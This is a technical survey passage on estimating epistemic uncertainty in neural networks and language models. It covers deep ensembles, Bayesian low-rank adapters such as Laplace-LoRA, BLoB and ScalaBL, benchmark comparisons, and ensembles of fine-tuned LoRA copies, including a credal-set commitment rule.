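Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) prove a related result for a simpler class of models in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples and so can fit the training data exactly. The models are random-feature regressors, which resemble neural networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer. Each ensemble member has its own $D$ random features, and all members train on the same $N$ examples,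 with $D>N$.

Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The variance among members at an input $x$ is their expected squared distance from their average, so it must be

$$\mathrm{Var}[h_D(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

where $h_D$ is a member and $h_\infty$ is the infinitely wide model. The variance therefore measures how much a member's prediction would be expected to change if the model became much larger. It does not directly measure how much the prediction would change with more data.

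The two can coincide in a special case. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[h_D(x)]=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

Here $r^2(x)$ is the variance that a Gaussian process would assign at $x$ after seeing the same data, and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as a Bayesian would, but the size of the variance still depends on $D$. With six examples, doubling the features from 200 to 400 roughly halves the variance, even though no data has been added.

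Even the ranking can change with more realistic features. Dern and colleagues fitted models with ReLU features to six points and found that the variance among ensemble members differed substantially in shape from the Gaussian process variance. They conclude that such variance matches no conventional notion of uncertainty and urge caution in safety-critical uses.

The theorem is exact for models trained without a penalty on large weights and holds approximately when the penalty is small. For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. On a housing dataset, ensembles of small networks generalised about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights. Dern and colleagues also cite Abe and colleagues, who found earlier that an ensemble's predictions correlated strongly with those of a single wider network on both familiar and unfamiliar images. By contrast, Ovadia and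 colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and saw no improvement under medium or heavy shift. However, their wider network had roughly four times as many weights as the original, while the ensemble had ten times as many, so they did not compare models of equal total size.

Jain and Bates (2025) give a more favourable account in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They begin with a bootstrap estimator, which retrains a model many times on randomly reweighted versions of the training data and computes the mutual information among the results. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches one as data accumulate, assuming that the model class contains the true model and that the data can identify a single best setting of the weights.

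Their analysis also shows what mutual information responds to. For a yes-or-no question with a true probability $p$ and a large dataset, it is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

The same variance therefore produces about 25 times as much mutual information when $p$ is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. Doubling the amount of data roughly halves the variance, and therefore the mutual information.

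The theorem concerns the bootstrap estimator, and the link to deep ensembles is empirical. When a network is retrained on reweighted data, its predictions can change because of the reweighting or the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a data part and a seed part. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it should capture only the seed part. They tested this by training ensembles on the original data and on each reweighted version, which took 110 networks for CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures give average size relative to the seed part.

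| Task | Data part | Deep ensemble | Rank correlation of ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Images of skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles by topic | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ensemble closely matched the seed part, which was the larger one in all four tasks. Together, the ratios imply that a deep ensemble captured roughly 55% to 80% of the full bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimator that is correct for large datasets.

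This argument has a gap. If the data single out one best setting of the weights and training finds it, every seed leads to the same model, so the seed part and the disagreement in a deep ensemble are both zero. A large seed part is therefore a sign that the theorem's conditions do not hold. Jain and Bates call the assumptions of a correct model class and a single best setting tenuous for deep networks, and note that the theorem is less informative when data are scarce.

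The two accounts agree that a deep ensemble measures how sensitive predictions are to the randomness of training. This sensitivity overlaps with ignorance because training is less constrained where data are sparse, as in the two-weight example. But a developer can change the sensitivity by altering the network's width or starting weights, without adding any knowledge. It is therefore easier to defend using disagreement to rank inputs within one ensemble than using its value in bits to compare models.

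### Errors that every member shares

In the experiment with digits and letters, the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, because it looks like a 1. The only labels available to each member were the ten digits, so none could answer that the image was not a digit. Additional members would have agreed on the same wrong label.

A simple calculation shows why adding members does not help. Suppose the members' predictions differ from the truth by a shared error $b$ plus independent individual errors with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average is

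$$b^2+\frac{v}{M}$$

Adding members reduces only the second term, and the disagreement among them estimates only $v$. Suppose the right answer should get a probability of 90%, but the members give it 20% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The averaged prediction is off by about 70 percentage points whether the ensemble has five members or five thousand, and the small spread makes the prediction look reliable.

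Ensemble members can share errors that come from the training data, the network design or the training objective. Different random starting weights can make members disagree only where the data and the design leave a choice open. If 80% of the relevant passages in the training text repeat a false claim, every member learns to give that claim a probability of about 80%. Because the members agree, the mutual information is almost zero, but the excess risk is at least 2.3 bits if the claim's opposite is the only right answer.

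Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust when the model class is wrong and the inputs change. A posterior distributes probability among the models under consideration, so it cannot represent uncertainty about an assumption they all share. Detecting an error in that assumption requires outside evidence, such as a correct label or a model built on different data.

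### The cost of separate training

An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train as one network. According to Ovadia and colleagues, it also needs $M$ times the computation and storage in use. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one set of weights.

Training a small image classifier five times is practical. But in an ensemble of language models with a trillion weights each, stored at two bytes per weight, every member takes up two terabytes, so five take up ten. Every member must also process every prompt, and to compare their distributions over whole answers, each must score text that the others generated.

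The larger obstacle is that a developer able to pay for five full training runs could instead train one larger model, or train one model for longer. The experiments by Dern and colleagues give little reason to expect the ensemble to predict better than a single model of the same total size. Splitting the budget for one frontier model among five members would make each of them weaker, and their disagreement would be evidence about those weaker models rather than the one users want to rely on. Even with five full training runs, disagreement would not reveal errors that all the members share. Less expensive methods start from one pretrained model and vary only small adapters or the fine-tuning, or they compare models that different developers have already trained.

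## Bayesian low-rank adapters

A Bayesian low-rank adapter makes an ensemble from one pretrained model by varying only a small set of added weights. The members share the pretrained weights, so a user stores those once and draws as many members as needed from a distribution over the added weights.

### How an adapter works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. If $W_0$ is one of these matrices and $x$ is its input, LoRA leaves $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

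$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank and is often 8. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model and then adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains $4{,}096^2$, or 16,777,216, weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$ weights, about 0.4% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 6 million adapter weights for Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning an adapter also needs far less memory, because the usual training algorithms store two running averages for every weight they adjust.

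### From one adapter to many

Ordinary fine-tuning produces one $A$ and one $B$. A Bayesian adapter replaces them with a posterior, a distribution over the adapters that remain plausible after seeing the fine-tuning data $D$. The prediction is an average over that distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,W_0,A,B)\;p(A,B\mid D)\;dA\,dB$$

In practice, a program draws perhaps ten adapters, runs the model with each and averages the predicted probabilities. It can then calculate the mutual information as it would for any ensemble.

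Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods are more useful for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, which means many different adapters can fit them. Fine-tuned models also tend to be overconfident, while large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated.

The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so every method approximates it. According to *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the methods differ mainly in which part of the adapter they treat as random. They also differ in what sets the amount of randomness.

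### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues start from an adapter that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the adapter weights move away from their trained values. If a small change in a weight ruins the fit, the data determine that weight closely. If a large change makes little difference, many values are plausible. The method turns this curvature into a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

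$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures the curvature summed over the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights toward zero.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, its logit for "yes" is $\theta x$, and the answer was "yes" in 20 of 25 training examples, all with $x=1$. Ignoring the prior, the best weight is $\log 4\approx1.39$, which gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Each example contributes a curvature of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so the total is 4 and the standard deviation of the weight is $1/\sqrt4=0.5$. With 2,500 examples in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The spread therefore narrows with more data, unlike the spread under dropout at a fixed rate.

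The uncertainty also depends on the input. At $x=3$, outside the training data, the logit is 4.16 with a standard deviation of 1.5 (for 25 examples). The trained weight alone gives "yes" a probability of 98.5%, while averaging over the Gaussian gives about 96%. At $x=0$ the logit is zero whatever the weight, so every weight gives a probability of 50%.

For a real adapter, $F$ would be a matrix with 6 million rows and columns. Yang and colleagues approximate it with a separate block for each layer and build each block from two smaller matrices. One of these would still be as large as the original weight matrix, so they compress it. To make a prediction, the method treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights near $\hat\theta$. This turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over logits, from which the program can sample without running the network again. The method sets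 $\lambda$ from the training data, so it needs no separate validation set.

### BLoB and ScalaBL

Laplace-LoRA adds uncertainty after training has finished. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this two-stage procedure leads to poorer estimates, and they learn the size of the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead. BLoB gives every entry of $A$ its own mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$. At each training step, it draws

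$$A=M+\Omega\circ\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains standard normal random numbers and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Training can then adjust both $M$ and $\Omega$ by following the gradient of the loss.

Minimising the loss alone would push the standard deviations toward zero, because noise usually makes the fit worse. The objective therefore includes the KL divergence from the learned distribution to a prior with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, which up to a constant is

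$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{ij}\big(M_{ij}^2+\Omega_{ij}^2\big)-\sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij}$$

The logarithm grows without limit as any $\Omega_{ij}$ approaches zero. With no data, minimizing the penalty gives $M_{ij}=0$ and $\Omega_{ij}=\sigma_p$, which is the prior. Data then shrink the standard deviations of the entries where noise would most worsen the fit.

BLoB adds no noise to $B$. If both matrices were random, their product would fluctuate so much early in training that a usable estimate would require an impractical number of samples. Keeping $B$ fixed between draws also halves the extra memory.

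For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, BLoB learns 32,768 standard deviations. ScalaBL, which Samplawski and colleagues describe alongside the other methods in their benchmark, needs only eight. It inserts a list $s$ of $r$ random scaling factors between the two matrices:

$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$$

Each factor strengthens or weakens one of the adapter's $r$ components. ScalaBL learns a mean and a variance for each factor with the same kind of objective as BLoB. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the same in every draw, so two sampled models can differ only in how strongly they apply the same eight learned components.

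### Training-Free Bayesianization

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a finished adapter without further training. Like BLoB, it makes only $A$ random, but it replaces BLoB's thousands of learned standard deviations with a single number, $\sigma_q$. The method first rewrites $B$ and $A$, without changing their product, so that the adapter's $r$ components point in perpendicular directions. It then gives stronger components proportionally less noise in $A$, so that the noise is equally large in each direction after multiplication by $B$.

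A binary search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ that keeps the model's performance on a set of known examples within a tolerance. In their tests, Samplawski and colleagues used the training data as the known examples and allowed the average loss on them to change by only about 0.3%.

This rule bases the noise on the average loss, so repeating every training example would not reduce $\sigma_q$ for the same adapter. The tolerance therefore acts similarly to a fixed dropout rate.

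### Two methods from 2026

*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) varies the amount of noise with the input. A small extra network computes a number $\alpha(x)$ from the input $x$, and each entry of $A$ gets noise with variance $\alpha(x)$ times the square of that entry. Fine-tuning with this noise raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests by about 2.9% for Llama-2-7B and 5% for Llama-3-8B, relative to ordinary LoRA. Training a vision model this way took 1.29 times the computation of full fine-tuning.

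Coscia and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by predicting an electronic property of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.35 for BaLoRA and 0.31 for an ensemble of separately trained adapters, and they call both correlations moderate. It is debatable whether BaLoRA's noise represents a posterior, because the noise changes with the input and a distribution over weights given the training data should not.

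The second method applies the idea of dropout to the adapter's components. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, switch each of the $r$ components on or off at random and learn each component's probability of being on. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adds 520 trainable parameters, compared with 2.1 million for BLoB. Across six multiple-choice datasets, its calibration error ranged from 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points, against 7 to 17 for ordinary fine-tuning. Learning the probabilities mattered, because switching off a fixed number of components at random gave worse results, even with the best choice of that number.

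Zhang and Ren's group also ran a test with free-text answers, which is rare in this literature. They had the model answer TriviaQA questions under several sampled adapters and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. The AUROC was 0.82 for both their method and BLoB, and 0.81 for Training-Free Bayesianization. The comparison does not include agreement among repeated samples from a single adapter, so it does not show whether varying the weights helped.

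### A benchmark for the methods

The papers that introduced these methods mostly used the same few multiple-choice tests. The *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski and colleagues, June 2026) repeats those tests under uniform conditions and adds harder ones. Some of its developers also created ScalaBL, one of the methods it compares. The text tests used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the image tests used Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion. All adapters had rank 8. Each sampling method averaged ten draws, the adapter ensemble had ten members, and all results are means over four random seeds.

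The first table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.9 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 19.7 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 17.5 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
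| Laplace-LoRA | 12.2 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| BLoB | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| ScalaBL | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 11.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Temperature scaling, which fits one number on held-out questions, came within 0.6 points of BLoB at every size. It uses only one setting of the weights, so its mutual information is always zero. A method that represents no uncertainty about the weights can therefore do almost as well on this test as one designed to represent it.

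Dropout and the adapter ensemble barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, except at 14 billion weights, where the ensemble did well. Laplace-LoRA was erratic. On ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, it made the 14B model badly underconfident. The model answered 97% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 56%.

Samplawski and colleagues attribute the similar results to what they call low headroom. Fine-tuning can add little on these tests because the base model already answers most of the questions correctly. On the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

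### The effect of more training data

Winogrande leaves more room for improvement. In each question, the model must choose which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to. The training sets come in several sizes, and fine-tuning on 640 examples raised the 8B model's accuracy from 51% to 76%. The next table gives that model's average loss for four training sets. The loss on a question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that always gave both options 50% would have an average loss of 0.69.

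| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
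| Training-Free Bayesianization | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

With few examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced many confident errors, and Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL avoided most of them. With 10,234 examples, all the methods gave similar results. This is expected, because a large dataset leaves few plausible adapters for the posterior to cover. The Bayesian methods therefore offer little benefit once a developer has collected enough data.

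Even the better methods were far from ideal at 160 examples. BLoB and ScalaBL answered about 74% of the questions correctly, yet their loss was slightly worse than that of an even split. (Their Brier scores, which punish confident errors less, were better than an even split.)

Temperature scaling looks strong here partly because it was fitted on more labelled data. Samplawski and colleagues used a validation set of 30,164 Winogrande questions, about 190 times the size of the smallest training set. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it does not need that many examples, but a developer who had them would use most of them for training.

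A model that has failed to learn can also have a low calibration error. On the smallest model, with 640 training examples, BLoB had a calibration error of 1.6 points, compared with 40 for ordinary fine-tuning. But BLoB's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 57%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty estimates are important for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B image model on yes-or-no questions from SLAKE, a dataset of questions about medical scans, and then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, models with ordinary adapters still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling again did about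 as well.

The Bayesian adapters made fewer confident errors on degraded images. But the uncertainty score was the total entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not separate disagreement between adapters from the spread of each adapter's prediction. Temperature scaling also raised this entropy, so the result is weak evidence that the posterior detected anything unfamiliar.

Calibration worsened under every method when the subject changed. Samplawski and colleagues trained the 0.6B model on OpenBookQA and tested it on university-level and school subjects from MMLU. On physics, BLoB's calibration error was 16 points, three times its error on OpenBookQA, while temperature scaling had an error of 19 and ordinary fine-tuning 38. In another test, models trained to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams did well under every method on the same problems written as formulas, but models trained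 on formulas did poorly on diagrams.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning gave the Bayesian methods a clearer advantage. In active learning, the model helps choose which examples people label, so that they can label fewer. The task was to look at the graph of a function and pick its formula from four options. Starting with ten labelled examples, each method trained an adapter from scratch, scored up to 1,000 unlabelled examples, received labels for the ten with the highest scores, and repeated. Dropout, the ensemble and the Bayesian methods scored examples by mutual information, and the single-adapter methods by entropy.

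Every method that used mutual information, except Laplace-LoRA, reached a lower test loss than the single-adapter methods. ScalaBL did best, the adapter ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization also did well, and BLoB did about as well as dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly from so few examples.

Mutual information is best suited to this use because it indicates where a label would settle a disagreement. However, the experiment changed both the choice of examples and the method of prediction. The Winogrande results show that Bayesian adapters can have a much lower loss on small training sets even when every method gets the same examples, so some of the advantage may not come from better choices. Depeweg and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly by comparing mutual information with total entropy as ways of choosing data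 for the same kind of network.

### Time and memory

The adapters are small, but each draw requires a run through the whole model. With ten draws, the sampling methods were all much slower than a single adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Ren's group found that predictions took about ten times as long with BLoB as with an ordinary adapter, and six to eight times as long with their own method. BLoB added only about 6% to the training time.

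Memory was less of a problem because Samplawski and colleagues ran the draws one after another, which kept peak memory about the same as for one adapter. Laplace-LoRA was the exception, as its memory use grew steeply with the size of the base model. It was also slower than a single adapter, although it does not run the network once per draw.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is probably the simpler choice for someone who only wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. They recommend Bayesian adapters mainly where the base model knows little about the task and fine-tuning data are scarce, and consider BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization the most promising. The general pattern held when they changed the adapter's rank or replaced Qwen3 with Google's Gemma 3.

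### Errors in the pretrained weights

All these methods share a limit that more draws cannot remove. In the formula for the averaged prediction, the integral runs over $A$ and $B$, while $W_0$ has one fixed value. If several sets of pretrained weights were plausible, the full mutual information between the answer and all the weights would split into two parts:

$$I(y;W_0,A,B)=I(y;W_0)+I(y;A,B\mid W_0)$$

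The model's uncertainty has two parts, uncertainty about what pretraining should have taught it and uncertainty about the adapter given the pretrained weights. A Bayesian adapter estimates only the second part, and only for the one set of pretrained weights it is attached to.

Wang and Shi's group prove that BLoB's Gaussian over $A$ is equivalent to a Gaussian over the full weight matrix, centred on $W_0+BM$, with no variance in most directions. For the layer with 16.8 million weights, the draws can vary in at most 32,768 independent directions, or one in 512. In all the others, the method treats the pretrained weights as certain.

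Suppose that after pretraining, the model gives a popular misconception a probability of 95% and the right answer 5%. The fine-tuning data are about something else, and the sampled adapters shift the logit on this question by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of the draws then give the wrong answer a probability between 93% and 96%. The mutual information is about 0.003 bits, while the excess risk is 4.3 bits. Taking a thousand draws would only make the estimate of the mutual information more precise.

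Larger adapter noise would increase the disagreement, but it could do the same on a question that the base model answers correctly. On prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the disagreement depends on the prior, the trained adapter and how the adapter responds to the prompt, none of which indicates whether pretraining got the answer right. In ScalaBL, an input that $A$ maps to zero has no uncertainty from that adapter. In BaLoRA, the noise can change a layer's output only in the directions that $B$ can produce. Coscia and colleagues see this as an advantage because the noise cannot disturb pretrained knowledge outside those directions, but the noise also cannot reveal an error there.

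### When the limit matters less

The limit matters less when the answer depends mainly on what the model learns in fine-tuning. In the logic-circuit task, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 39% to 84%, so most of the useful knowledge came from the new data. Similarly, a pretrained model can read a company's support requests but was not trained on the company's private categories for sorting them. If two adapters fit the labelled examples equally well but sort a new request differently, their disagreement reflects missing information that more labels could supply.

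Even then, all the adapters depend on the base model's representation of the input. If the pretrained model misrepresents a technical term or misses a detail in an image, every sampled adapter may repeat the mistake. Bayesian adapters also help only when the new task has little training data. On the graph-and-formula task, with 10,000 training examples, ordinary fine-tuning of the 8B image model had a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for BLoB and 0.14 for ScalaBL.

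## Ensembles of fine-tuned copies

A developer can also build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, then compare the copies. Each copy comes from its own training run, whereas the members of a Bayesian adapter ensemble are drawn from a fitted distribution. But all the copies start from the same pretrained weights, so anything fine-tuning does not change is identical in all of them.

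### What varies and what the copies inherit

The developer fine-tunes several copies of a model from the same weights, changes something between runs, and gives every finished copy the same prompt. The developer can then average the copies' probabilities or compute a mutual information from them, as in a deep ensemble. What the copies' disagreement means depends on what the developer changed.

The random seed has less influence in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, where it sets all the starting weights. In fine-tuning, it sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, such as the matrix $A$ of a low-rank adapter. Resampling the fine-tuning data reveals answers that depend on a few examples. Changing the learning rate, the adapter's rank or the layers it modifies reveals answers that depend on choices the developer could reasonably have made differently.

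The two-weight model used earlier for deep ensembles shows the effect of a shared starting point. It predicts $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and in its training data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Suppose pretraining ended with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the fine-tuning data the two inputs are again equal, but $y$ is now twice their value, so the weights must add up to 2. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, so every copy ends at 1.3 and 0.7, however the examples are ordered or resampled. For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, all the copies predict 1.3.

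That prediction comes from the random start of pretraining, and nothing in either dataset supports it. If pretraining had ended with weights of 0 and 1, every copy would have predicted 0.5. Changing the fine-tuning settings can make the copies disagree somewhat. A copy that may adjust only the first weight ends with weights of 1.8 and 0.2 and predicts 1.8, but it still keeps the second weight it inherited from pretraining.

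Copies of a language model all inherit its facts and misconceptions, along with its design and tokenizer. They also share any systematic mistakes in the fine-tuning labels, because every resample draws on the same labels.

### The first LoRA ensembles

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used low-rank adapters to make such ensembles practical. Their base model, LLaMA-13b, took up 25 gigabytes and each adapter only 30 megabytes, so the base model with five adapters needed little more storage than the base model alone.

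Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained five rank-8 adapters with different seeds on each of six multiple-choice datasets. Averaging the five adapters' predictions usually improved accuracy and calibration over a single adapter. A heavy penalty on large values in the adapter matrix $B$, which keeps each copy close to the pretrained model, also tended to improve calibration but often reduced accuracy. They recognised that starting every copy from the same pretrained model correlates the members and may limit the benefit of combining them.

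Their tests concerned the averaged prediction, but Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, also examined the disagreement among ensemble members. They trained five rank-8 adapters for Mistral-7b on CommonsenseQA and, separately, on the STEM and social science questions of MMLU. After about three passes through CommonsenseQA, the adapters began to overfit. Their accuracy barely fell, but they became more confident in their wrong answers. Averaging their predictions reduced this overconfidence considerably because the adapters were often confident in different answers. On the MMLU subjects, the ensemble was not significantly better than a single adapter, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets.

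Mutual information did not reliably indicate which subjects the fine-tuning had covered. Adapters trained on STEM questions disagreed more on new STEM questions than on social science or commonsense questions, which were absent from their fine-tuning data. Balabanov and Linander suggest that STEM is hard for the model to learn, while it retains solid knowledge of the other subjects from pretraining. If so, the disagreement depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data.

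Adapters trained on CommonsenseQA had a different problem with STEM questions. Many of their wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information, which means that all five adapters spread probability across the possible answers in much the same way. Young warned that, in ensembles generally, this shared spread makes ignorance look like aleatoric uncertainty.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) still uses the seed-only recipe. It estimates what it calls knowledge-based uncertainty by taking one greedy answer from each of five rank-8 adapters and computing the semantic entropy of the five answers. Greedy decoding ensures that the answers differ only because the weights differ, but it discards each adapter's confidence. Five adapters that all assign 51% probability to the same one-token answer get the same score as five that all assign it 99%. If the five answers count equally,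 the score can take only seven values, from 0 to 2.32 bits.

*Soft Specialists* (2026) trains its adapters jointly under a common objective and also proposes using their disagreement as a signal of epistemic uncertainty. The objective helps determine how far the adapters diverge, but they all still share the same base weights.

### Five deliberately different adapters

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, vary the fine-tuning settings on purpose. For each dataset, they train five adapters on a frozen base model:

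| Adapter | Matrices it modifies | Rank | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention: query, value | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Attention: query, key, value, output | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | Attention: output; feed-forward: gate, up | 16 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | Attention: query, value; feed-forward: down | 4 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | Attention: key, value; feed-forward: gate | 8 | 0.0001 |

Each adapter also has its own seed and bootstrap sample of the training data. The ensemble therefore tests how sensitive an answer is to fine-tuning choices that the data do not determine.

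A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone treats as plausible without choosing among them. Here it contains the predictions of the five adapters and every weighted average of them. Each possible answer $a$ gets a lower and an upper probability, which are simply the smallest and largest that any adapter assigns to it:

$$\underline P(a)=\min_m p_m(a),\qquad \overline P(a)=\max_m p_m(a)$$

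The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. In that case every adapter ranks the answer first, and so does every weighted average of their probabilities. Otherwise the system returns all the answers whose upper probability is at least as high as the largest lower probability.

For example, suppose five adapters answer two multiple-choice questions. On the first question, every adapter gives the options A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%. On the second, the adapters differ:

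| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 85% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Adapter 2 | 80% | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Adapter 3 | 75% | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Adapter 4 | 30% | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| Adapter 5 | 30% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Lower probability | 30% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Upper probability | 85% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

On the first question, A's lower probability is 60% and no other answer's upper probability exceeds 20%, so the system returns only A. On the second, A's lower probability is 30%. The system rules out C and D, whose upper probabilities are below 30%, but B's upper probability is 43%, so it returns both A and B.

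The averaged predictions are identical on the two questions, so a system that stored only the average would treat both the same way. Mutual information is zero for the first question and 0.23 bits for the second, so it does distinguish them. But a developer would still have to choose a threshold for it, and it does not show that B is the serious alternative.

The rule is stricter than a unanimous vote. Suppose one adapter gives A 45% and B 20%, and another gives A 50% and B 48%. Both may rank A first, but A's lower probability (45%) is below B's upper probability (48%).

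Free-text answers need an extra step, because adapters can give the same answer but begin it differently. In one test, the question was what families make for Diwali, and the passage described the meals they prepare. The probability of starting with "special" ranged from 3% to 94% across Llama's adapters, mostly because some were more likely to use a capital letter. Manchingal and colleagues therefore write out the likely complete answers, use the adapters to check which ones mean the same, and add up the probabilities. All five candidate answers had the same meaning, with a total probability between 78% and 87%. That left at most 22% for answers that had not been written out, which was too little to support a rival, so the system committed to an answer. The reference answer, "special holiday meals", was among the five.

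### How well the commitment rule works

Manchingal and colleagues tested adapters trained on OpenBookQA on 500 questions from OpenBookQA and 500 from ARC-Challenge. The last column below gives the same adapters' accuracy when a threshold on the entropy of their averaged prediction selects the same share of questions.

| Dataset and base model | Committed | Right when committed | Right with averaging |
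|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

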